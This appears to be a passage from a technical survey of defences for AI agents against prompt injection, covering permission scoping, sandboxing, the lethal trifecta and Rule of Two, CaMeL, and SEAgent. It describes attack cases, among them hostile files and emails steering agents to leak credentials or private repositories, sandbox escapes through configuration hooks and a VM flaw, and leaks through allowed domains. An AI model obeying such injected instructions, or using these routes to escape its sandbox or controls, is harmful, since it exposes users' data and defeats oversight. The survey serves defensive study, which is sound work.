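An attacker could also use an email to try to influence the model that writes the policies. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool call that the old one did not. Any other policy requires approval from a person or a predefined rule.

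On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, a similar test with ten types of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. Three kinds of attack aimed at the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly.

The main tests simulated a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions. The results therefore came mostly from the policies the model wrote, and little from the guarantee that permissions only shrink. The first policy, without updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest rate of any automatic setting, and review by a security-conscious person reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would have had few to consider.

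The AgentDojo tests also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout, so they provide less evidence about preventing an agent from reading too much. On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

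*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a March 2026 paper, objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that hostile tool results might cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver in the current version addresses the second objection as long as the approver is careful. The objection about correct policies still stands, because Progent enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one.

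Shi and colleagues measure how many legitimate tasks the agent completes, not how many necessary actions Progent wrongly refuses. The agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent when Progent approved every expansion of the policy, but fewer when the first policy stayed fixed, which suggests that fixed policies blocked some necessary work. In the to-do list example, an agent that could never widen its first policy would find Alice's email but be unable to do any of the tasks in it.

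### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

MiniScope uses the scopes that services already publish, so it doesn't need a model to write rules. It ranks a service's scopes by the functions each one unlocks. The agent submits a plan of its tool calls, and a solver finds the set of scopes that covers them all while minimising Σ cost(v)·x_v, where cost(v) is the number of functions scope v unlocks and x_v is 1 if the agent receives that scope and 0 if it does not. If the plan requires a scope the agent lacks, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse it or allow it once, for the session or permanently.

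Zhu and colleagues tested it with model-generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added 1 to 6% to the running time. Language models given the same job did worse. Proprietary models found the smallest set of permissions in 70 to 83% of cases, and open models in 20 to 34%. Most of the proprietary models' errors gave the agent too much access.

MiniScope is designed to grant enough access for everything in the agent's plan if the user agrees, so its main drawback is that it interrupts the user. Over three simulated months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18 to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. One simulated user saw a quarter as many prompts as they would have if every function had needed separate approval. Real people might answer differently, and the study did not measure how often they would refuse something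 they needed.

In the email attack, MiniScope would not stop the agent from writing to a stranger if the user had already let it send email, because that permission covers every recipient. Progent can restrict the recipient, but it relies on a model to identify the right one. Zhu and colleagues chose MiniScope's coarser permissions deliberately, because people asked to approve every recipient might start approving everything without reading.

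Both systems assume an honest user, so they offer no protection against attackers who run their own agent, as GTG-1002 did.

### The parser-bug agent before and after

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa report that a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. According to one report they cite, a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent with such broad access into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. A token restricted to reading that public repository would have prevented this.

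The table applies the same comparison to the parser-bug agent. The middle column describes a plausible careless set-up, and the third follows OpenAI's recommendations.

| Permission | Before scoping | After scoping | What a hostile instruction could still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All those the developer can access | The parser's repository only | Misuse of code from that repository |
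| Changes to code | Any branch the developer can change | Draft pull requests only | A harmful change in a draft |
| Packages | Any package from the internet | Approved packages only | A request for an unapproved package, which the rules reject |
| Security tests | The agent can edit or disable them | Repository rules block unsafe changes | A failed attempt that appears in the logs |
| Merging and release | Whatever the developer can do | None | An attempt to persuade the human reviewer |
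| Credentials | The developer's saved tokens | Short-lived credentials held by a broker | Permitted actions until the credentials expire |

With broad permissions, one hostile file could expose the developer's other projects or put unvetted code into the product. With narrow permissions, the worst outcomes are a misleading draft and misuse of the parser's own code. That misuse is still serious if the code is confidential, and scoped credentials cannot fully prevent it because the agent has to read the code to fix the bug.

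Permissions also can do little about the approved tests. The tests run code that the agent has just edited, so permission to test is in practice permission to run new code. That code's access depends on the machine it runs on.

### When the task outgrows its permissions

Critics object that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. An assistant that summarises issues today may need write access tomorrow to fix a failing build, and then access to another repository for the next job. If its permissions are too narrow, it keeps stopping to ask for more. Developers may then give it broad access permanently or, as OpenAI warns, switch to a tool with fewer controls.

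Defenders of narrow permissions reply that permissions can grow with the task, as they do in Progent, MiniScope and the MCP specification. This answer is reasonable when the initial permissions cover most of the work, but weaker for open-ended jobs, where the agent may need more access after each new discovery. The system's safety then depends on whoever approves the extra access, who may know little more about the task than the agent does.

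Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a compromise they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each borrowed permission expires and uses part of a budget that refills over time. Administrative powers use more of the budget than write access, which uses more than read access. The agent can see how much each permission uses and can return those it no longer needs. Software outside the model enforces the budget, so the agent cannot exceed it even if it ignores these amounts. The researchers have not tested the idea, and they acknowledge that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget.

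An agent can also cause harm by combining permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email could send those records to someone who should not have them. Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and Zhu and colleagues describe a similar limit in MiniScope. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

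## The case for isolating the agent's code

Once the parser-bug agent's approved tests start running, the harness can no longer monitor what they do. They can open files, start other programs and contact the internet without another tool call. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team, argues that this is why checks inside the application cannot contain an agent that runs code. Operating-system limits can do better because they cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

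Developers can decide which files, services and outside addresses any program can reach, even though nobody can list in advance everything a new program might do.

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the agent's rightful user, Anthropic concludes that only egress control and limits on which files the agent could read would have stopped the theft. We can't estimate from one prompt how often such tricks succeed, but a defence that relied on the model to notice this one would have failed in almost every run.

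### Fewer interruptions

Isolation also saves people time. Without a sandbox, an agent either asks before most commands, which teaches people to approve without reading, or runs them unchecked. Inside a well-designed sandbox, it can edit and test freely and needs to ask only before reaching outside it. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. When they do stop, it is mostly to request internet access.

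Both figures come from vendors describing their own products, and they count different things. They also measure convenience rather than security, since even a sandbox that allowed everything would avoid interrupting users. The security benefit depends on what the sandbox blocks.

### One command through four layers

Suppose the parser-bug agent runs the tests with a single shell command, and one of the packages the tests load is hostile. Four layers of protection limit what the package can do.

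**File access.** The command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, so it cannot change files such as the startup files in a developer's home directory that run whenever a terminal opens. NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block writes outside the project but only recommends blocking reads. Many products also restrict reads less than writes, so the package may still be able to read the developer's saved keys.

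**Process limits.** The command starts a test runner, which starts further programs, and each inherits the same restrictions. On Linux, the seccomp filter can also limit the requests programs can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. Developers also need to consider background services, which run outside the sandbox with their own permissions. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command communicate with the main service of Docker, a popular container tool, effectively gives the command access to the whole machine.

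**Egress control.** In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. The parser's tests don't need the internet, so the list can stay empty. The hostile package then can't send a key anywhere, even if it has read one.

**Separation from the host.** The host is the machine that runs the sandbox. Its kernel enforces the other three layers, so a package that exploited a flaw in the kernel could defeat all three at once. Giving the sandbox its own kernel keeps that damage inside the sandbox.

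File and network limits depend on each other. If the tests had open internet access, the package could send out any key it found. If they had no internet access but could write anywhere, the package could alter a program that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, where outbound traffic is not restricted. Anthropic advises anyone who loosens one limit to check that this does not undo the other.

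Egress control is difficult because data can leak through an allowed site. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, which must contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy had checked where the request was going but not whose account it would reach. It now passes only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as permission to use everything that domain offers, so allowing a code-hosting site, for example, may also allow publishing to it.

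Anthropic said when it launched the sandbox in 2025 that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". In its current documentation, Anthropic is more cautious and writes that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary". By default, the proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic and relies on the hostname that the program supplies. For anyone who needs a stronger guarantee, Anthropic recommends a proxy that inspects encrypted traffic.

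### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much of the host they expose. In the table, a mounted folder is one the developer makes available inside the sandbox, and a hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines. gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles requests that would otherwise go straight to the host's kernel.

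| Type | Shared with the host | Cost | Failure it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) | The kernel and, in many set-ups, most readable files | Little set-up and almost no delay | Writes outside the project and traffic to unapproved sites, but not an attack on the kernel |
| Container, such as Docker's | The kernel and any mounted folders | Medium set-up, plus upkeep of the container's contents | Misuse of the agent's other tools as well as its commands, if the whole agent runs inside, but not an attack on the kernel |
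| Container with gVisor | The kernel, with gVisor in between, and any mounted folders | Container start-up on infrastructure that someone must maintain | Direct attacks on the host's kernel, though perhaps less reliably than a virtual machine |
| Virtual machine, including small "microVMs" | The hypervisor, the hardware and any mounted folders | The most set-up, the time to start an operating system, and less visibility for security tools | Takeover of the sandbox's own kernel, but not a flaw in the hypervisor or damage to mounted folders |

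NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation for agents that run arbitrary code and considers gVisor the next best option. It argues that the delay from virtualisation is often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* also describes a virtual machine as the strongest separation, but suggests the lighter command sandbox for everyday work on a developer's computer.

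Anthropic uses different types of isolation for different products. In claude.ai, Claude runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, where the code cannot access the user's computer. Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox because developers want it to work with their own files and tools, and most of them can judge a shell command when Claude asks for an exception to the sandbox's limits. Cowork's users often can't, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user selects. The user can make a folder read-only, or let Claude edit its files but not delete them.

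The virtual machine also caused problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out and left code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because they were harder to audit inside, so the virtual machine no longer isolates them. Corporate security software could not monitor activity inside the machine either. Companies can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

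Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that its hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor had been dependable, and that the part that failed was the proxy it had built itself. This is a good reason to use well-tested components and concentrate reviews on custom ones, though well-tested components can also fail. In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's research sandbox failed, outside researchers reported a weakness in Cowork's local virtual machine. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that Anthropic made Cowork run in the cloud by default, but that people who still ran it locally remained exposed.

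### Keeping secrets out

The parser's tests may need no passwords, but a developer's laptop usually holds many. NVIDIA advises starting each sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the task requires. By default, however, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, and the sandbox has no built-in list of files to hide.

Developers can list secrets for Claude Code to either block entirely or mask. Masking gives the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to hosts the developer has approved. Hostile code then never holds the secret, although it may still be able to use it at those hosts. To mask part of a file, the developer supplies a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default, so Anthropic recommends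 blocking the file when in doubt.

Cloud services can keep secrets outside the agent's sandbox. Claude Code's cloud version, for example, holds the user's GitHub token in a proxy, which adds the token only after confirming that the agent is pushing code only to its assigned branch. A hostile instruction could still make the agent push bad code to that branch, but not to any other.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a credential broker to developers who build their own agents. It also warns that although a secrets manager stores keys securely, the agent's code can read any key that a developer copies from it into the sandbox. One key has to be inside so that the sandbox can connect to OpenAI. OpenAI assumes that the agent's code can read this key too, and allows the key to be used only for that connection.

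### Files that run later

A sandbox limits a program only while it is running, but the files the program writes can remain afterward. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that other tools or people may later run an agent's scripts and build steps outside the sandbox. If the parser-bug agent changes a build script and the developer then builds the project from an ordinary terminal, the script runs with the developer's full access. Reviewing the change first or building inside a sandbox would reduce the risk.

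The agent's configuration files are especially sensitive. They can define hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments, and commands that start MCP servers. Both often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit its configuration may be able to escape it. NVIDIA recommends that only the user be able to change these files, by hand, and that the agent not be allowed to ask for permission to change them.

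Several products now take a similar approach. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to its main configuration files, and the only way to lift that protection is to turn off file isolation altogether. Codex makes its configuration folder read-only, along with `.git`, where the version-control system Git keeps its records and its own hooks. In Zed, another code editor, an agent cannot even request permission to write to `.git`.

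A downloaded project can also contain configuration written by a stranger. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on material from a project before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for that agreement. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

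In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported seven sandbox weaknesses across four leading coding agents. The vendors have fixed most of them, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*. Cursor released a fix in version 3.0.0, and OpenAI released one in Codex 0.95.0 and paid the researchers a reward. Google rated two weaknesses in its Antigravity coding tool as less severe because, it said, they depend on social engineering or on a developer trusting a malicious project. Google reportedly did not patch those two, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google's reasoning is not very reassuring, because developers routinely open other people's projects.

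### Packages and throwaway environments

Package downloads make egress control harder, since an agent that cannot reach the internet cannot install anything new. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's cloud version handles this by splitting the job into two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets it needs, and it installs the packages the developer specified. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the developer has enabled internet access. This suits the parser bug, because the developer knows beforehand which packages the tests use. The setup phase is still a risk, because a hostile package would have access to both secrets and a network. That phase should therefore install only vetted packages.

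An agent that discovers halfway through a job that it needs another package has to get access some other way. In Claude Code's auto mode with the sandbox on, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and a reviewer model judges the list together with the command. Approval opens those hosts for that command only. When Claude Code asks the user instead, the user can allow access for the rest of the session or permanently. NVIDIA objects to approvals that persist, because an attacker can later exploit access the user granted for a good reason. Asking the user every time is safer in principle, but it brings back many of the interruptions the sandbox was supposed to remove. Having a reviewer model approve hosts for one command at a time seems a reasonable compromise if the model is good enough.

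However the agent gets its access, an allowlist controls only which sites it can reach. OpenAI notes that its domain rules do not establish whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. A package from an approved site can still be malicious, in which case the sandbox has to contain it.

NVIDIA also recommends throwing sandboxes away. A sandbox that runs for months collects old credentials, downloaded packages and code from earlier projects, all of which an attacker could use. Developers can create a new one for each task or rebuild it on a schedule, perhaps weekly for a virtual machine. The claude.ai containers last for one session, which limits the damage but leaves Claude without a lasting workspace there. Deleting a sandbox doesn't remove anything that has already left it, such as a harmful draft that the parser-bug agent has submitted.

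### What the current defaults leave open

OpenAI turns on Codex's local sandbox by default, but Anthropic leaves Claude Code's off until the user or an administrator enables it. The table is based on the vendors' current documentation.

| Agent | Default sandbox | Limits when the sandbox is on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Off | Commands can write to the project and a temporary folder, and new domains need approval | Commands can read almost all files; file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside |
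| Codex on the user's machine | On | Commands can write to the workspace and temporary folders, with no network | MCP servers, connectors and browser tools have separate controls |
| Zed | On for its terminal and fetch tools | No writes outside the project or to `.git`, and no network | Ordinary Windows shells have no sandbox |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Virtual machine | A proxy allows a default list of sites and holds the GitHub token | Whatever the allowed sites make possible |
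| Codex in the cloud | Container | The agent works offline and without the setup secrets | The setup phase has network access and secrets |

One setting can change these limits a great deal. If a Codex user turns on network access but not the network proxy, commands can contact any site. Cursor's sandbox comes with a list of allowed domains, but according to a Cursor forum reply, a company's own list replaces it rather than adding to it. An administrator who doesn't know this could block sites that developers need, which might tempt them to work around the sandbox.

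Claude Code can run commands outside its sandbox in two cases that a developer could easily overlook. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user has to approve the retry in manual mode, while a reviewer model decides in auto mode. If the user has already written a rule that allows the command, the retry needs no further approval. Codex is stricter in one respect, since on macOS it refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the limits.

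Companies can block both of the ways Claude Code can run commands outside its sandbox, using settings that developers cannot override. They can require the sandbox, make Claude Code quit if the sandbox is unavailable, and forbid retries outside it. OpenAI similarly imposes a sandbox on its own staff's Codex agents. OpenAI (2026) describes a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI still lets certain routine commands, such as those for viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox without approval.

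Exceptions like these are hard to avoid because some ordinary tools don't work inside a sandbox. Docker does not run in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs cannot connect from it. A developer can exclude such a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with the developer's full access. If the excluded tool takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent may be able to edit that file before the tool runs. Anthropic suggests keeping exclusions as narrow as possible.

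Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is not enough for unattended work, because it does not cover file tools, MCP servers or hooks. The company recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, a tool still in testing that applies the command sandbox's operating-system limits to the entire agent. On Linux, the runtime identifies the sensitive files to protect only at startup and may miss any that appear later, so Anthropic tells users to check what the agent created before relying on it.

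## The case for limiting which actions may be combined

An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email can leak those records without exceeding its permissions or leaving its sandbox, because egress controls have to allow traffic to the mail server. Some specialists therefore want rules that cover sequences of actions and the movement of data, as well as individual tool calls.

A developer can limit which actions an agent combines by having the harness track three yes-or-no facts about a session: whether the agent has read content that an outsider might have written, whether it has reached private data, and whether it can act externally. These facts have 2^3 = 8 possible combinations, and the developer can forbid the one in which all three are true. The harness then blocks any call, or removes any tool, that would make all three true, however good the agent's reasons seem.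 Writing rules by reviewing sequences one at a time would not be feasible, because an agent with 12 tools can call them in 12^6 = 2,985,984 different sequences over six steps, and many jobs take dozens of steps. Most of those sequences are equivalent for security purposes.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The forbidden state's popular name, the "lethal trifecta", comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the external communication, but they cannot do this when users combine tools from different sources, which MCP encourages.

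Developers can easily create this combination by accident. An email inbox contains private data, and any stranger can write to it. GitHub's MCP server provided all three capabilities by itself, since it could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests. Ways to send data out can also be hard to spot, because loading an image or offering the user a link can be enough.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea by limiting an agent to two of three properties within a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection: it can process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, or change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a fresh session partway through, the agent should not work autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check on its actions.

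The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's rule adds changes of state, so it also covers an agent that an attacker steers into deleting files or making a payment. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomes this addition and calls the rule the best practical advice available while no filter is reliable.

The table shows how Meta would design four agents. Its last column combines Meta's caveats with some inferences.

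| Properties | Meta's example | How the design limits the remaining property | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent visits only addresses that trusted sources returned | The user confirms without reading, or the agent gives a misleading answer |
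| Untrusted input and external action | A research assistant that fills in web forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins | The agent submits something harmful to a public site |
| Private data and external action | An internal coding agent that can change production systems | A filter admits only content from approved authors | The agent makes a mistake, or an attacker takes over an approved author's account |
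| All three | An email assistant that reads all mail, searches the inbox and sends replies | None, so a person must supervise it, or the developer must restrict its senders, data or recipients | The supervisor approves a bad message |

An agent may also move between these designs during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because any hostile text the agent read online is still in its prompt.

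After the rule appeared, Willison objected that Meta's diagram labeled as "safe" the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state. An agent that reads public comments and can edit a company's website could do serious damage without seeing any private data. Meta has since revised the diagram. Meta also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and says it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. For instance, the agent in Anthropic's log that uploaded an engineer's access token could have done so without reading anything hostile, so it could have satisfied the rule by having only two of the three properties.

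The rule can also be stricter than it first appears. The parser-bug agent reads files that an outsider may have influenced, works in a private repository, and changes state when it submits a draft pull request. It therefore has all three properties and needs supervision, which the draft's reviewer provides.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads

Session-wide flags are coarse because they treat one calendar entry and a whole payroll database as the same private data. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a more selective approach, in which the system makes it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action once the agent has taken it in. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns restricts what the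 agent can do.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What hostile content could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Almost nothing, because the model does not read it |
| Plan then execute | The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Produce a false answer about its own document |
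| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside content | Change the values that the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and readers | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model composes its reply | Influence the reply through the data that remains |

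Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a second recipient or a search of the inbox, because neither was in the plan. It can still alter the body of the email, so the boss may receive a false schedule.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a fixed program with labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

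1. A trusted planner, which is a model that sees the user's request but no outside content, writes a short program. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the channel's messages in a variable that the planner never reads.
3. A quarantined reader, a second model without tools, receives the messages and returns an email address.
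4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. Bob's address inherits the channel's label, because it came from there.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that the developer wrote. The policy receives the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

A hostile message in the channel cannot add a step, because the planner finished the program before anything read the message. But it could cause the reader to return an attacker's address. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block the attacker's address, but it would also block the legitimate request, since Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

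That side effect is large in practice. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of ordinary tasks with its policies off, but only 37.5% with them on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that across all of AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Both sets of reruns come from researchers proposing alternatives to CaMeL, and SecureClaw's used an adapted version, so a carefully tuned CaMeL might do better. Still, the two results are similar enough that the loss is probably real.

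The banking tests also give some idea of how much each part of CaMeL contributes. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain, so fixing the plan in advance should be enough to stop it. With the policies off, only 5 of 622 completed runs under attack ended in a successful injection. Two of those five came from a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, so the plan no longer limited the agent's actions. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

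The fixed plan did better on these figures, stopping nearly every attack with much smaller drawbacks, but AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew that the plan was fixed would presumably focus on changing the values inside it, and the labels matter against that kind of attack.

Models should recover some of the lost work as they improve, because a CaMeL planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, and stronger models do this better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies on multi-step professional tasks. It reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planning cannot recover a task that the policies forbid. In the banking tests, both models' success rates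 fell to 37.5% once the policies were on.

CaMeL's labels are also imperfect. Garby and colleagues found cases where its interpreter loses track of a label, for example when a secret determines which part of a program runs. They also note that CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three other gaps: CaMeL trusts the user's first prompt, attackers may manipulate its output, and information can leak through side channels such as timing. Because it trusts the first prompt, CaMeL offers no protection against a user who lies about their purpose.

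### Whole plans, sub-agents and screens

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, which can waste a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a company that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits this approval, CaMeL might spend a long time analysing an alert before refusing to disconnect the computer. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of every state it could reach and checks each path before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planner as a counterexample, so the planner can add the missing approval.

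CaMeLoT can also enforce requirements about what must eventually happen, such as closing or escalating every incident ticket the agent opens. To keep the map finite, it assumes a loop might repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. CaMeL must still check facts that emerge only while the program runs, such as who is allowed to read a particular document.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a group of agents can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each one. The main agent may copy text from a database into the request it sends to a sub-agent, whose planner then treats that text as a trusted instruction. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

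On a version of AgentDojo with sub-agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without this protection, but the researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might.

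Fixing a plan in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planner has to anticipate every window or pop-up that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that such plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on the AgentDojo benchmark. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A hostile page could not add actions to the plan, but false content on the screen could push the agent down the wrong branch. Policies offer little help here, because the same kind of click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site.

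In a browser, developers can limit which sites the agent uses. Foerster and colleagues think rules on web requests suit browser agents well but are hard to apply to a whole desktop. In December 2025, Google described such limits for the agent in its Chrome browser. For each task, Chrome would keep one list of sites whose content the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A hostile page then could not get the agent to enter data on a site outside the second list. The page might still get the agent to post data on a listed site that accepts posts from the public, much as data can leak through an allowed domain in a sandbox.

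### SEAgent's information-flow graph

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which lets an agent choose its next action as it goes but records what may have influenced each choice. SEAgent keeps a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, and adds an arrow whenever information moves from one to another. Each tool has fixed labels for what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive its action is; and whether its output is verified or personal.

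Developers then write rules about paths through the graph. One of Ji and colleagues' rules blocks any path from an external tool with unverified output to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Another stops the agent from sending email after reading highly sensitive personal data. In one example, a text message contains an instruction for a messaging agent to have a settings agent uninstall an app. The settings agent never reads the message, but the graph connects the two agents, so SEAgent blocks the uninstallation.

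With these two rules and two others, SEAgent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. On another benchmark, API-Bank, Ji and colleagues found that SEAgent wrongly blocked no tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed three or more. They don't report how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the same rules would block, so these results can't be fairly compared with CaMeL's, even though SEAgent appears to lose much less work.

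The 5.13% amounts to two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would allow both tasks. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also remove the protection the label was meant to provide.

SEAgent depends heavily on these labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. The labels cannot change while the agent runs, so a tool that returns both verified and unverified content gets a single label. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Progent blocks calls that its policies do not cover. SEAgent's default is less likely to interrupt legitimate work, but it can let a harmful action through if the developer forgets a rule.

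### Budgets and tests of capability pairs

Much simpler limits can restrict a chain without tracking any data. The harness can cap the number of steps, running time, spending, rate of actions and number of sub-agents. OpenAI advises companies to confirm that they can enforce limits on execution and delegation, because an agent that keeps repeating itself can disrupt services, run up costs or spread errors. Caps may also help with overeager agents, since there is some evidence that agents overstep more on long runs.

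A rate limit is especially useful against bulk theft. Suppose a support agent normally needs about 20 customer records an hour. A cap of 50 would rarely interfere with its work, but copying 10,000 records would take at least 200 hours, which gives the company time to notice.

Delegation needs a cap that covers the whole task. If every agent may start three sub-agents, four levels of delegation can produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 sub-agents. The harness should also count their steps and spending against the main agent's budget, or the agent could get a new budget by delegating. None of these caps would stop a short chain, though, such as reading a valuable secret and sending it away, which may take only two calls.

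Developers can look for short chains before they release an agent. OpenAI recommends making tests of combined capabilities an essential part of security testing, and singles out two pairs. An agent that can access sensitive data and send information externally can disclose that data, and an agent with a shell and unrestricted internet access can bypass controls on its other tools. An agent with 12 tools has 66 pairs, which a team could realistically review, and 220 sets of three. A tester might put a harmless marker in a private record, ask the agent to handle a document with a planted instruction, and check whether the marker gets out by any route.

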